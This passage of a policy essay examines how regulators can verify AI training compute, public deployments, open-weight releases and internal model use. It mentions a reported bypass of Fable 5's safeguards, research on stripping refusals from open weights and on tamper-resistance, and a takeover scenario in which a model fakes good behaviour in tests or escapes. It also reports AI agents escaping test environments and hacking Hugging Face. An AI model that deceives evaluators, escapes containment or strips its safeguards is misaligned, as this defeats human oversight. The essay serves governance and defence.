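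Synthetic data also makes a model's total training compute harder to determine. For Microsoft's phi-4, which used an unusually large amount of it, generating the data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the data, so phi-4 also benefited from the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-4o, which nobody would count toward phi-4's total. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, went further and used models to generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and grading rules. Epoch AI doubts that the number of operations used to generate such material reflects its value.

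A developer or customer can also improve a model's performance after training by running it for longer. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold, if it makes many attempts or reasons at greater length. Tools add more capability without further training, as when a coding product gives the model access to files and a terminal. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues for including inference in any measure of a model's potential, but a regulator could not know how much inference a model will use when training ends, because customers decide how long to run it. Heavy inference still needs chips, though. Barnett points out that if dangerous results take enough inference, only large clusters could produce them, and a regulator might already be watching those.

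GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 as its best model, shows that training compute has become a less reliable guide to how advanced a model is. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would put it below California's threshold of 10²⁶, but the estimate is rough enough that the true figure could be above it. A threshold meant for the most advanced models should not leave much doubt about whether it covers one of them.

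Epoch AI still expects new capabilities to appear mostly among the models with the largest compute budgets, and considers training compute useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly recommends thresholds as a "filter" that leads to further scrutiny. That seems right for the existing laws, under which the developer of a wrongly included model has to do some paperwork. The argument is weaker for a hard cap, which would stop some harmless projects and let through some dangerous ones.

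### When is the total final?

Before pre-training, a company has to reserve tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so it knows roughly how much compute the training will use. The EU relies on this in its notification rule. According to PPC Land, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or expecting to meet it, and must give their estimate and their method. Erben and colleagues propose that the duty begin when a developer commits the resources for pre-training, though they also want a clearer definition of how certain the developer must be that it will meet the threshold.

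The compute used in later training is harder to predict because a developer can continue for as long as the model improves. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with fourfold to fivefold a year for pre-training. Under California's definition, further training can take a model over the threshold after its release. A model released at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations would cross it after another 16 hours of training in the Abilene building.

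Governments also disagree about which way to move a threshold. A fixed threshold covers more models each year as developers spend more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pressed for a higher EU threshold to spare local companies. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but had not committed to doing so by April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass it within months. Raising the threshold would limit the burden of regulation, while efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. Both arguments can be correct, because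 the first is about which models are the most advanced and the second is about which are dangerous.

### Training across several sites

A developer can split a training run across multiple data centers. Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to do so, since a local grid may not be able to power all the chips they want. Rahman cites a 2025 study that found it technically feasible to link large data centers for a single run. The study's example used 23 data centers, drawing 10 GW in total and connected by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber.

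Chips normally exchange model updates constantly during training, so developers prefer to keep them together. Newer methods let each site train separately for a while between exchanges, with some loss of efficiency. Google published a version in 2026 that can handle partial hardware failures and different types of chip in the same run. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that reinforcement learning suits this arrangement because it needs fewer updates between devices.

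Sites the size of those 23 are still easy to find, but a training run can now be larger than any one building could support. A regulator would have to add up all the computing capacity a developer owns or rents, then establish which sites were used for the same run. For smaller sites, it may be unable to do even the first of these. Rahman concludes that a well-funded developer could use distributed training to evade compute rules, and recommends countermeasures that include chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower protection.

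### Asking whoever rents out the chips

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider has part of the missing record. It knows who the customer is, how many chips they have and for how long, because it needs this information to bill them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should require providers to keep these records and report very large users. Providers normally can't read a customer's code or data, but many monitor power use and network traffic, which can hint at whether the customer is training a model. The customer may be able to disguise the training, however.

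A customer's bill is enough to calculate the most computation that the customer could have done. Ten thousand H100s rented for 30 days could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations if they ran at full speed throughout in the faster 8-bit format. California could therefore rule out a reportable run on those chips without looking inside the account, but the EU could not. A larger bill doesn't prove that a customer trained anything, because the customer may have spent the whole period running a chatbot, but there are few customers of that size and a regulator can question them. Heim and colleagues say that a 10²⁶ run would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent of peak. The formula for chips and time gives about 38,000 in the 16-bit format and half as many in the 8-bit format, but even 19,000 chips would be hard for a provider to overlook.

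The US government began to build such a system in 2023, when an executive order by President Biden called for cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even a revived system could miss a customer that divided its work among several providers, since none of them would know how much compute the customer used in total. Heim and colleagues compare this with bank customers who split a large payment to avoid a report, and suggest that providers record the rate at which a customer uses compute as well as the total. They also warn that work may move to countries with looser rules unless many governments adopt the scheme.

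The scheme loses most of its value when the developer owns the data center. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing that a company supplies to itself, so that developers could not avoid them by calling their use internal. But the company would then be reporting on its own conduct. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so Oracle's invoices are a separate record of what OpenAI had available. By contrast, SpaceX runs Colossus 2 and develops the Grok models, and Google trains Gemini in its own data centers. An inspector at either company would have to start from its internal job records and find another way to confirm that they were complete.

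## Public deployment: what becomes visible when a model is released

A company cannot sell a model openly and keep it secret, because customers have to be able to find it and send it requests. An inspector with an account can find out in about a minute whether a model is on sale, but may need the company's internal job records to learn how much computing went into it.

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5, which the company had launched three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) still had access at 9:01 p.m., so he ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute and recorded the result. At 9:59 p.m. the request failed with an error message recommending an older model. His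 access had therefore ended about 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Nobody outside a company can use a script like this to time a halt to a training run.

Release also exposes what a model does. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened an investigation into X over its Grok tool in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, where the public could see the evidence. Anthropic, two governments and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but within three days of the launch US officials had a report in which Amazon researchers got around them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the finding minor because eight other models could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anyone who obtained the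 Amazon report could repeat that comparison, which outsiders could not do for a model that only its developer can use.

### What a release still hides

Customers can't tell from a model's name alone which model will answer them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for possible misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. If they flag a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

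*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that another safeguard weakened Fable 5's answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without notifying users. Outsiders learned of this from a paragraph in Anthropic's 319-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, and after a day of protest the company agreed to make the safeguard visible. Testing would probably not have revealed it. Anthropic estimated that it affected 0.03 percent of traffic, so someone who sent 10,000 ordinary requests would have encountered it about three times and might well have attributed the poor answers to chance. Users are better at noticing changes that affect their everyday work. Earlier in 2026, developers complained that unannounced changes to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had made it worse.

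A company can also release a model to a few chosen customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. The model's existence was public, but few could test it, and European regulators were not among them. The director of the EU's AI Office told lawmakers in May that talks with Anthropic had not yielded access, LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. On July 1 the Commission said that an invitation to its cybersecurity agency had "not yet concretely materialized," according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

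A rule on public deployment therefore has to define how many customers make a release public. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that even an earlier research program for "a small set of external customers" might have counted as public deployment. If so, Anthropic's safety policy would have required it to publish a risk discussion immediately.

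Outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for how widely a model is used. Three days after launch, Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people," which may mean people who could use it rather than people who did. Outsiders also had to rely on Anthropic's word in a dispute over Mythos in the spring. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to about 120 companies. One reported reason was a shortage of compute. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint," according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Outside estimates of Anthropic's chips could not have settled the dispute, since they measure capacity and not use.

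### Checking which model answers

A company that hosts a model has a reason to swap it for a cheaper one, since customers pay for the advertised model and can't see the servers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies several ways to do this. The company can store the weights at lower precision, send a random share of requests to another model, or detect benchmark questions and use the advertised model only for those. A regulator faces the same problem if a developer submits one version of a model for evaluation and serves another.

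*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers a statistical check of whether a service runs the model it claims to run. The auditor sends the service a prompt and gets one answer, then runs the claimed model many times on the same prompt on a separate computer. The auditor gives every answer a numerical score and notes where the service's answer ranks among the others. If the service runs the claimed model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the ranks spread out evenly over many prompts. If they bunch up, say in the lowest quarter, something is different, which could be the model, the precision of its weights, extra fine-tuning or a hidden instruction.

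A dishonest provider can dilute the evidence by cheating only some of the time. If it sends a fraction *q* of requests to the substitute, the auditor sees a mixture:

answers served = (1 − *q*) × claimed model + *q* × substitute

If a provider substitutes another model on a fraction *q* of requests, the average difference shrinks in proportion to *q*, so the number of prompts needed for a simple test of averages grows as 1/*q*². An auditor who needs 100 prompts to catch a complete replacement would need about 10,000 to catch substitution on a tenth of requests. The prompts also have to look like ordinary traffic, or the provider can route them to the genuine model.

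The larger difficulty is that the auditor needs a copy of the claimed model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it to check a company that hosts it, but an outside auditor has no copy of Fable 5 or a GPT model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) addresses this case using only the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services return with their answers. According to the paper, tests based only on outputs or style are often not robust against realistic substitution.

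A regulator could make up for the missing copy by requiring the developer to preserve the version it submitted for evaluation, then comparing the public service with that version. But the result would depend heavily on the prompts. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the more than 95 percent of sessions where no classifier is triggered, so the public service could pass a comparison on everyday questions even if its cybersecurity safeguards were missing.

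### Legal powers over a release

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had powers well beyond those of an ordinary customer. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers in three articles of the AI Act. Article 91 lets the Commission's AI Office demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alert, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself, through an API or by other means, including access to source code. Article 93 lets it order a developer to reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

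The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first-choice tool in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It may not have enough staff to make much use of other tools. Christoph cites a report recommending that the Commission's AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and describes the unit for the riskiest models as small.

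These powers reach American and Chinese developers too, but only once they place a model on the European market, as the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) points out. Recent incidents may be an early test of how much that condition matters. AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and three other firms. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that formal investigations could open that month. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers the incidents.

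California relies on publication. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report before they publicly deploy a model above the state's compute threshold. The report must cover catastrophic risks, the developer's evaluations and the role of outside evaluators, but nobody has to approve it. If outsiders knew that a model was over the threshold, they could easily spot a missing report, because the model would be on sale with nothing on the company's website. But they may not know whether GPT-5 is over the threshold, as Epoch AI's rough estimate of its training compute showed.

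In 2026, the US federal government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through an export-control letter from the Commerce Department, without a law written for the purpose. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use the models anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everybody. It restored Mythos 5 to some US organizations after a second letter on June 26, and Fable 5 to the public on July 1. By then, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards.

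The order worked within hours, though its legal basis was doubtful. The department treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to grant this power, and a customer with employees in Canada sued. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government also kept the order secret. Willison could time Anthropic's compliance but could not read the order itself.

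Before GPT-5.6 launched, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American company. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms that on June 26 the company opened the model only to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that there were about 20 partners, all approved by the government. After further government testing, OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9.

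A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted," as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, and pointed to a June 2 executive order that rules out mandatory licensing. The order also set up a voluntary scheme in which companies show the government new models up to 30 days before release, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders could see that access was narrow and then widened, but not how free OpenAI had been to refuse.

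### Delaying release while development continues

While a release is on hold, the developer can usually go on using the model to build the next one. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, argues in AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* that this makes delay alone a poor safety policy. Lifland is mainly worried that an AI with the wrong goals, or a handful of people in control of one, could seize power. The argument has four premises:

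1. A company puts a new model to work on AI research before the public can use it, and the model helps to build its successor.
2. Once such a model fully automates the research, its goals determine those of the successor.
3. When a successor capable of taking over comes up for release, it will be too late to stop it. It may fake good behavior in tests, outmaneuver the people deciding or escape, and competitive pressure will favor release anyway.
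4. In the meantime, a wide gap between internal and public models leaves society unaware of what AI can do and concentrates power in a few hands.

Lifland tentatively concludes that governments and companies should not delay release unless they also slow development and internal use. This conclusion depends mostly on the third premise. If testers could reliably recognize a dangerous successor and officials could hold it back, a check at release would still be quite useful.

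The gap between internal use and public release in 2026 came mostly from a company's own caution. By Lifland's account, Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on February 24. It released Fable 5, the first model of that class for general use, 105 days later, on June 9. The government's request delayed GPT-5.6 by about 13 days, and its order took Fable 5 off the market for 19. The order may also have slowed internal work, since it covered foreign employees.

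The obvious reason to delay a release is to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some in every major operating system and browser, and attackers could have used those too. Lifland considers the catastrophic risk from such models quite low, but accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because wide release also equips defenders and helps people learn what to expect. Defense is probably harder in biology than in cybersecurity, but a model may be able to refuse dangerous biology requests with less harm to defenders.

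A company could instead delay every release to give defenders a permanent lead. Lifland argues that this would be costly and require great discipline, and that a sudden jump later could catch society unprepared. It also matters who the defenders are. CEPS notes that early access to Mythos went to companies as large as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns against concentrating AI power. The case for waiting seems strongest when the delay has a specific purpose, such as fixing known software flaws, and ends once that purpose is met.

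Release also helps other people's AI research. Safety researchers get better models to study and work with, but rival developers can use the same models to speed up their own work or train on the answers. Lifland calls this acceleration "plausibly the biggest downside" of release, though probably smaller than the benefits. Anthropic weakened Fable 5's answers on AI development because it feared speeding up developers who lack comparable safeguards, according to the system card quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for such research. Lifland mentions such safeguards as a possible remedy, but they also widen the gap in AI research, the skill the whole argument depends on.

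Lifland suggests that companies reverse the usual order and release models close to automating AI research before using them for that research. Anthropic (2026) proposes the milder step of extending regular risk reports to internal models that are substantially riskier than those for sale.

### A model that customers never see by name

Suppose a company sells a bookkeeping service, a legal research tool and a coding assistant, all running on its best model, which it never offers separately or mentions. It is unclear whether that model counts as public. Thousands of customers depend on it, and they will notice if the bookkeeping service starts inventing invoices, but they can't tell whether the cause is a new model, a new instruction or an ordinary software bug. The rank-based test can't be applied because the company has made no claim about which model it runs. Competitors also can't measure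 the model properly through a service that accepts only invoices.

Regulators can find out things about a product's underlying model that customers can't. Under the AI Act's preamble, a developer that builds its own general-purpose model into a product it sells in Europe counts as having placed the model on the market. The AI Office could then use Article 91 to ask which model runs each product. The draft amendments that Christoph examined in May 2026 would also make the office the sole supervisor of products whose maker built the underlying model. In California, the company might argue that it had deployed a bookkeeping service rather than a frontier model. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice a missing safety report, since they wouldn't know there was a model to report on.

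A regulator could require a register that lists the model behind each product and the date of every change, and an inspector could check it against server records. Without a register, even a ban on a model would be hard to enforce. If officials ordered the bookkeeping service offline, any customer could confirm that it was gone, as Willison did with Fable 5. But the company could keep running the same model in its legal research tool, and that tool's customers would have no way of knowing.

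## Open-weight release: easy to see, irreversible once copied

A company can switch off a model that it keeps on its own servers, even if outsiders can't tell which of its products run on it. It gives up that power when it publishes the weights. On November 4, 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI put the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face. Anyone can confirm the release on the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, but nobody, including Moonshot, can find out where all the copies are or what people are doing with them.

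### What a download hands over

The weights are the expensive part of a model. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model with free software, without an account or an internet connection. They can also train it further, compress it, combine it with other models and share the result. They usually don't get the training data, so they couldn't easily rebuild the model from scratch, but they can do all of this without rebuilding it.

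*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

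Publication also ends the developer's supervision. On a hosted service, the developer can check customers' identities, watch for misuse, close accounts and run separate filters on requests, like the classifiers on Fable 5. People who download a model can leave out such filters, and the developer has no log of their requests, so it could not give a regulator records of use even if it cooperated fully.

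Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of open text models altered specifically to disable their safeguards. Other models have few refusals to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

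Withdrawing published weights is much harder than recalling a faulty car. The carmaker knows how many it sold, nobody can duplicate the car at home, and most owners want the repair. Revoking an account is easier still, since the user doesn't have to do anything. Published weights are more like a leaked document, which a court can have removed from a website but not from every hard drive. They may be worse, because the holder can use them to do work and can also improve them. The copies are permanent, but the danger they pose may decline as defenders fix the flaws the model could exploit.

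### Safeguards meant to survive release

Because a developer can't supervise a published model, researchers have tried to build protection into the weights. One approach, *tamper-resistant training*, simulates an attacker who retrains the model on harmful material, then adjusts the weights so that the retraining fails or damages the model's other abilities.

The results have mostly been disappointing. Casper and colleagues note that the inventors of these defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other teams attacked the same kinds of defense, the best lasted only several hundred training steps, each an adjustment of the weights after one batch of examples.

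*A Few Steps Further* (2026), which tests six defenses, helps explain the difference. Earlier researchers had overturned the original conclusions about two of them by changing details such as the random seed or the prompt format. Attackers also choose how long to train, and those who can run 100 rounds can usually run 1,000. *TamperBench* (2026) is designed to make such tests comparable. It applies the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, some with added defenses.

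The other approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, they first used a list of suspicious terms to remove documents related to biological threats. In the strictest version, they dropped every document with at least two terms, about 8 percent of the main training text. In a milder version, they ran some of the flagged documents through a small AI classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering increased computation by less than 1 percent.

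The researchers then tested the models on biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without being very dangerous. When a filtered model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, it did no better than chance. Its scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. It also largely resisted relearning the missing subject when the researchers retrained it on that subject for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defenses had withstood.

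That is a large improvement from a low base. The retraining used about 0.06 percent as many tokens as the original training and took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker could cheaply continue for longer, but they suspect that good training material is harder to get than computing time. The public dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. If they are right, filtering would hinder an amateur much more than a state weapons program.

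However careful the filtering, a model that never learned a subject can still use a document about it that someone provides. Adding a second defense reduced this problem, but no combination of defenses in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents.

Later work has been mixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering worked better on larger models. This is encouraging, but the largest model they tested had 1.8 billion parameters, less than a thousandth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion. *DETER* (2026) explores whether developers can do better than filtering by using the dangerous text during training to make the subject harder to learn later.

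By contrast, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined the Deep Ignorance models and found that the way a model stores its weights affects how much retraining can restore. One rearrangement of the weights raised a filtered model's final score by 8.7 percentage points. A regulator therefore can't certify a model as safe to publish just by confirming that it lacks the dangerous knowledge.

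Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model, Moonshot filtered security-related data out of the later stages of training but kept general programming tasks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports the company's own comparison on a test of writing working attacks for recently disclosed software flaws. A version trained without this filtering solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. Hacking draws on much the same skills as ordinary programming, so it is probably harder to filter out than a specialized branch of biology.

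### What officials can still limit

The best opportunity to intervene is before publication. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying customers on October 23 and published the weights 12 days later. A regulator with authority over the company could have used those days to test the model and, if necessary, forbid the release. The regulator would have needed more than ordinary customer access, because the important question is what the model can do after someone retrains it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

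After publication, officials can pressure the companies that distribute and run the model. Hugging Face can take down a file, which makes it harder for casual users to find, but Casper and colleagues say that such sites struggle to identify all the models that break their rules. Companies that run open models for customers are a better point of control because they have accounts and payment records, so they can refuse a customer much as Anthropic can.

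Many users will depend on these companies because the largest models don't fit on a home computer. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up 5.6 terabytes:

2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 5.6 × 10¹² bytes

Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter reduces their size to 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding them takes 18 H100s. That is too many for most hobbyists, but a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could easily get them. Regulators can barely detect a hidden cluster of thousands of chips, so they have no realistic chance of finding one with 18.

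Officials can also punish people who use a model to cause harm. Hacking, fraud and producing synthetic child sexual abuse material are crimes whatever software the culprit used. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing such material, according to Casper and colleagues. But punishment comes after the harm, and the developer can't tell investigators who made a particular request.

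### European and Chinese rules

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, including the technical documentation that regulators can normally demand. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, just as they would for a closed model. According to the act's preamble, compliance may be harder after an open release, which is one reason developers must notify the Commission early. The Commission could order Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro from Europe, and the company could remove the download page, but copies already on European computers would still work.

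The European rules are also weak against people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning rarely comes close to that, so someone who uses it to remove a model's safeguards would usually escape those duties.

China may intervene before a developer publishes a model's weights. On October 16, 2026, it released a draft list of technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, including 23 related to AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposed bans cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defense or critical infrastructure.

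AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that China's draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through an API. In June, the US government instead treated remote use of Fable 5 as an export. China's distinction makes more sense for keeping control, because a developer can shut off an API later but can't retrieve an installed copy.

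China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Chinese AI companies had reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would limit the adoption of their technology abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would stay online, but the company might need a license before uploading a successor that contained restricted technology.

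### How long can a limit on closed models last?

Open models can also weaken government limits on closed ones. If a government holds back a closed model, an equally capable open one may soon be available to everyone, including the people it most wanted to exclude. The newsletter Risky Business made this argument in a headline, *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

The strength of the argument depends on how far behind open models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on an index of general ability and looks back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index. In cybersecurity there are estimates from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and from Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier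 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Source | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, best overall | 93 days on December 3, 2026 |
| Raschka | General | Amazon's Ergo, best American | 177 days on December 3, 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
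| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The difference may arise because developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. But the lag in cybersecurity seems to be shrinking, since AISI measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

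Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, and 148 days later anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on Raschka's index. The US order kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 of those days. If the order had still been in force in November, it would have been withholding a model that was weaker overall than a free one. It might have remained useful a little longer against hacking, where open models are further behind.

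Defenders could benefit from that extra time. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. A few months' warning of that ability would give software companies a chance to deliver their updates faster.

The argument is weaker against limits on training or internal use. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score privately before they release anything. Anthropic had been using Mythos internally since February, and the wait for Kimi K3.1 Pro from that point was more than eight months. A limit on Anthropic's internal work from the beginning could therefore have had an effect for much longer than a limit on release.

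Open developers might also progress more slowly if closed models stayed private, because some rely on distillation from stronger models, which requires access to them. Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to advance what AI can do in cybersecurity, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If Moonshot made this lag a rule, delaying the release of closed models would delay its own releases too. But the policy is voluntary, and a competitor might see the delay as a chance to take the lead.

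The effect of a limit therefore depends heavily on which developers it covers. If only the United States capped training, a Chinese company could match the best American model within months and then publish a better one. A cap that also covered Chinese developers would not lose its effect this way. Similarly, if only the United States banned open releases, the ban would remove Ergo but leave the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro online. If China had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro and comparable models closed, the general lag might have been closer to Ergo's six months than to three.

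### The case for publishing weights

Open weights let outsiders check claims instead of taking them on trust. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models, which later let other researchers show that removing knowledge doesn't guarantee resistance to tampering. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier, without a company having to approve the experiments.

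Publication also puts pressure on prices. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges half as much for the model as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. Once the weights are public, other companies with enough chips can also offer the model if its license allows, so customers don't have to rely on one supplier.

Some users are drawn to open models mainly because nobody can switch them off. The June order left Fable 5's users without the model over a dispute they had no part in. A foreign hospital that runs its own copy of an open model doesn't have to worry that Washington or Anthropic will shut it down. A rule that let governments disable every copy would also give them power over that hospital.

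Whether these benefits outweigh the risks depends partly on how much harm a dangerous open model would do. In early October, Nathan Lambert, a prominent defender of open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level of hacking ability and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. A wave of serious software vulnerabilities followed, which some people called "Black October." In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it. The wave doesn't settle the question, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and people can fix flaws that are disclosed.

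The case for releasing weights openly seems strongest for models well behind the frontier, since defenders have had time to prepare for what those models can do. If a model leads in a dangerous skill, its developer could first give the weights to a few outside laboratories under contract. The laboratories could test what abilities retraining brings out while the developer can still decide not to publish.

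## Internal use: what outsiders can learn about AI at work inside its developer

A developer can use a model internally without publishing its weights or selling access to it. Staff can have the model write code, run experiments or plan strategy without telling anyone. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21, 2026, it attributed the attack to two of its models. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. The other was a more powerful, unreleased model, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog," as The Next Web reported.

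### From experiment to daily reliance

A model is in internal use once employees rely on it for real work, whereas in testing they only measure what it can do. A model can move from one to the other without anybody noticing.

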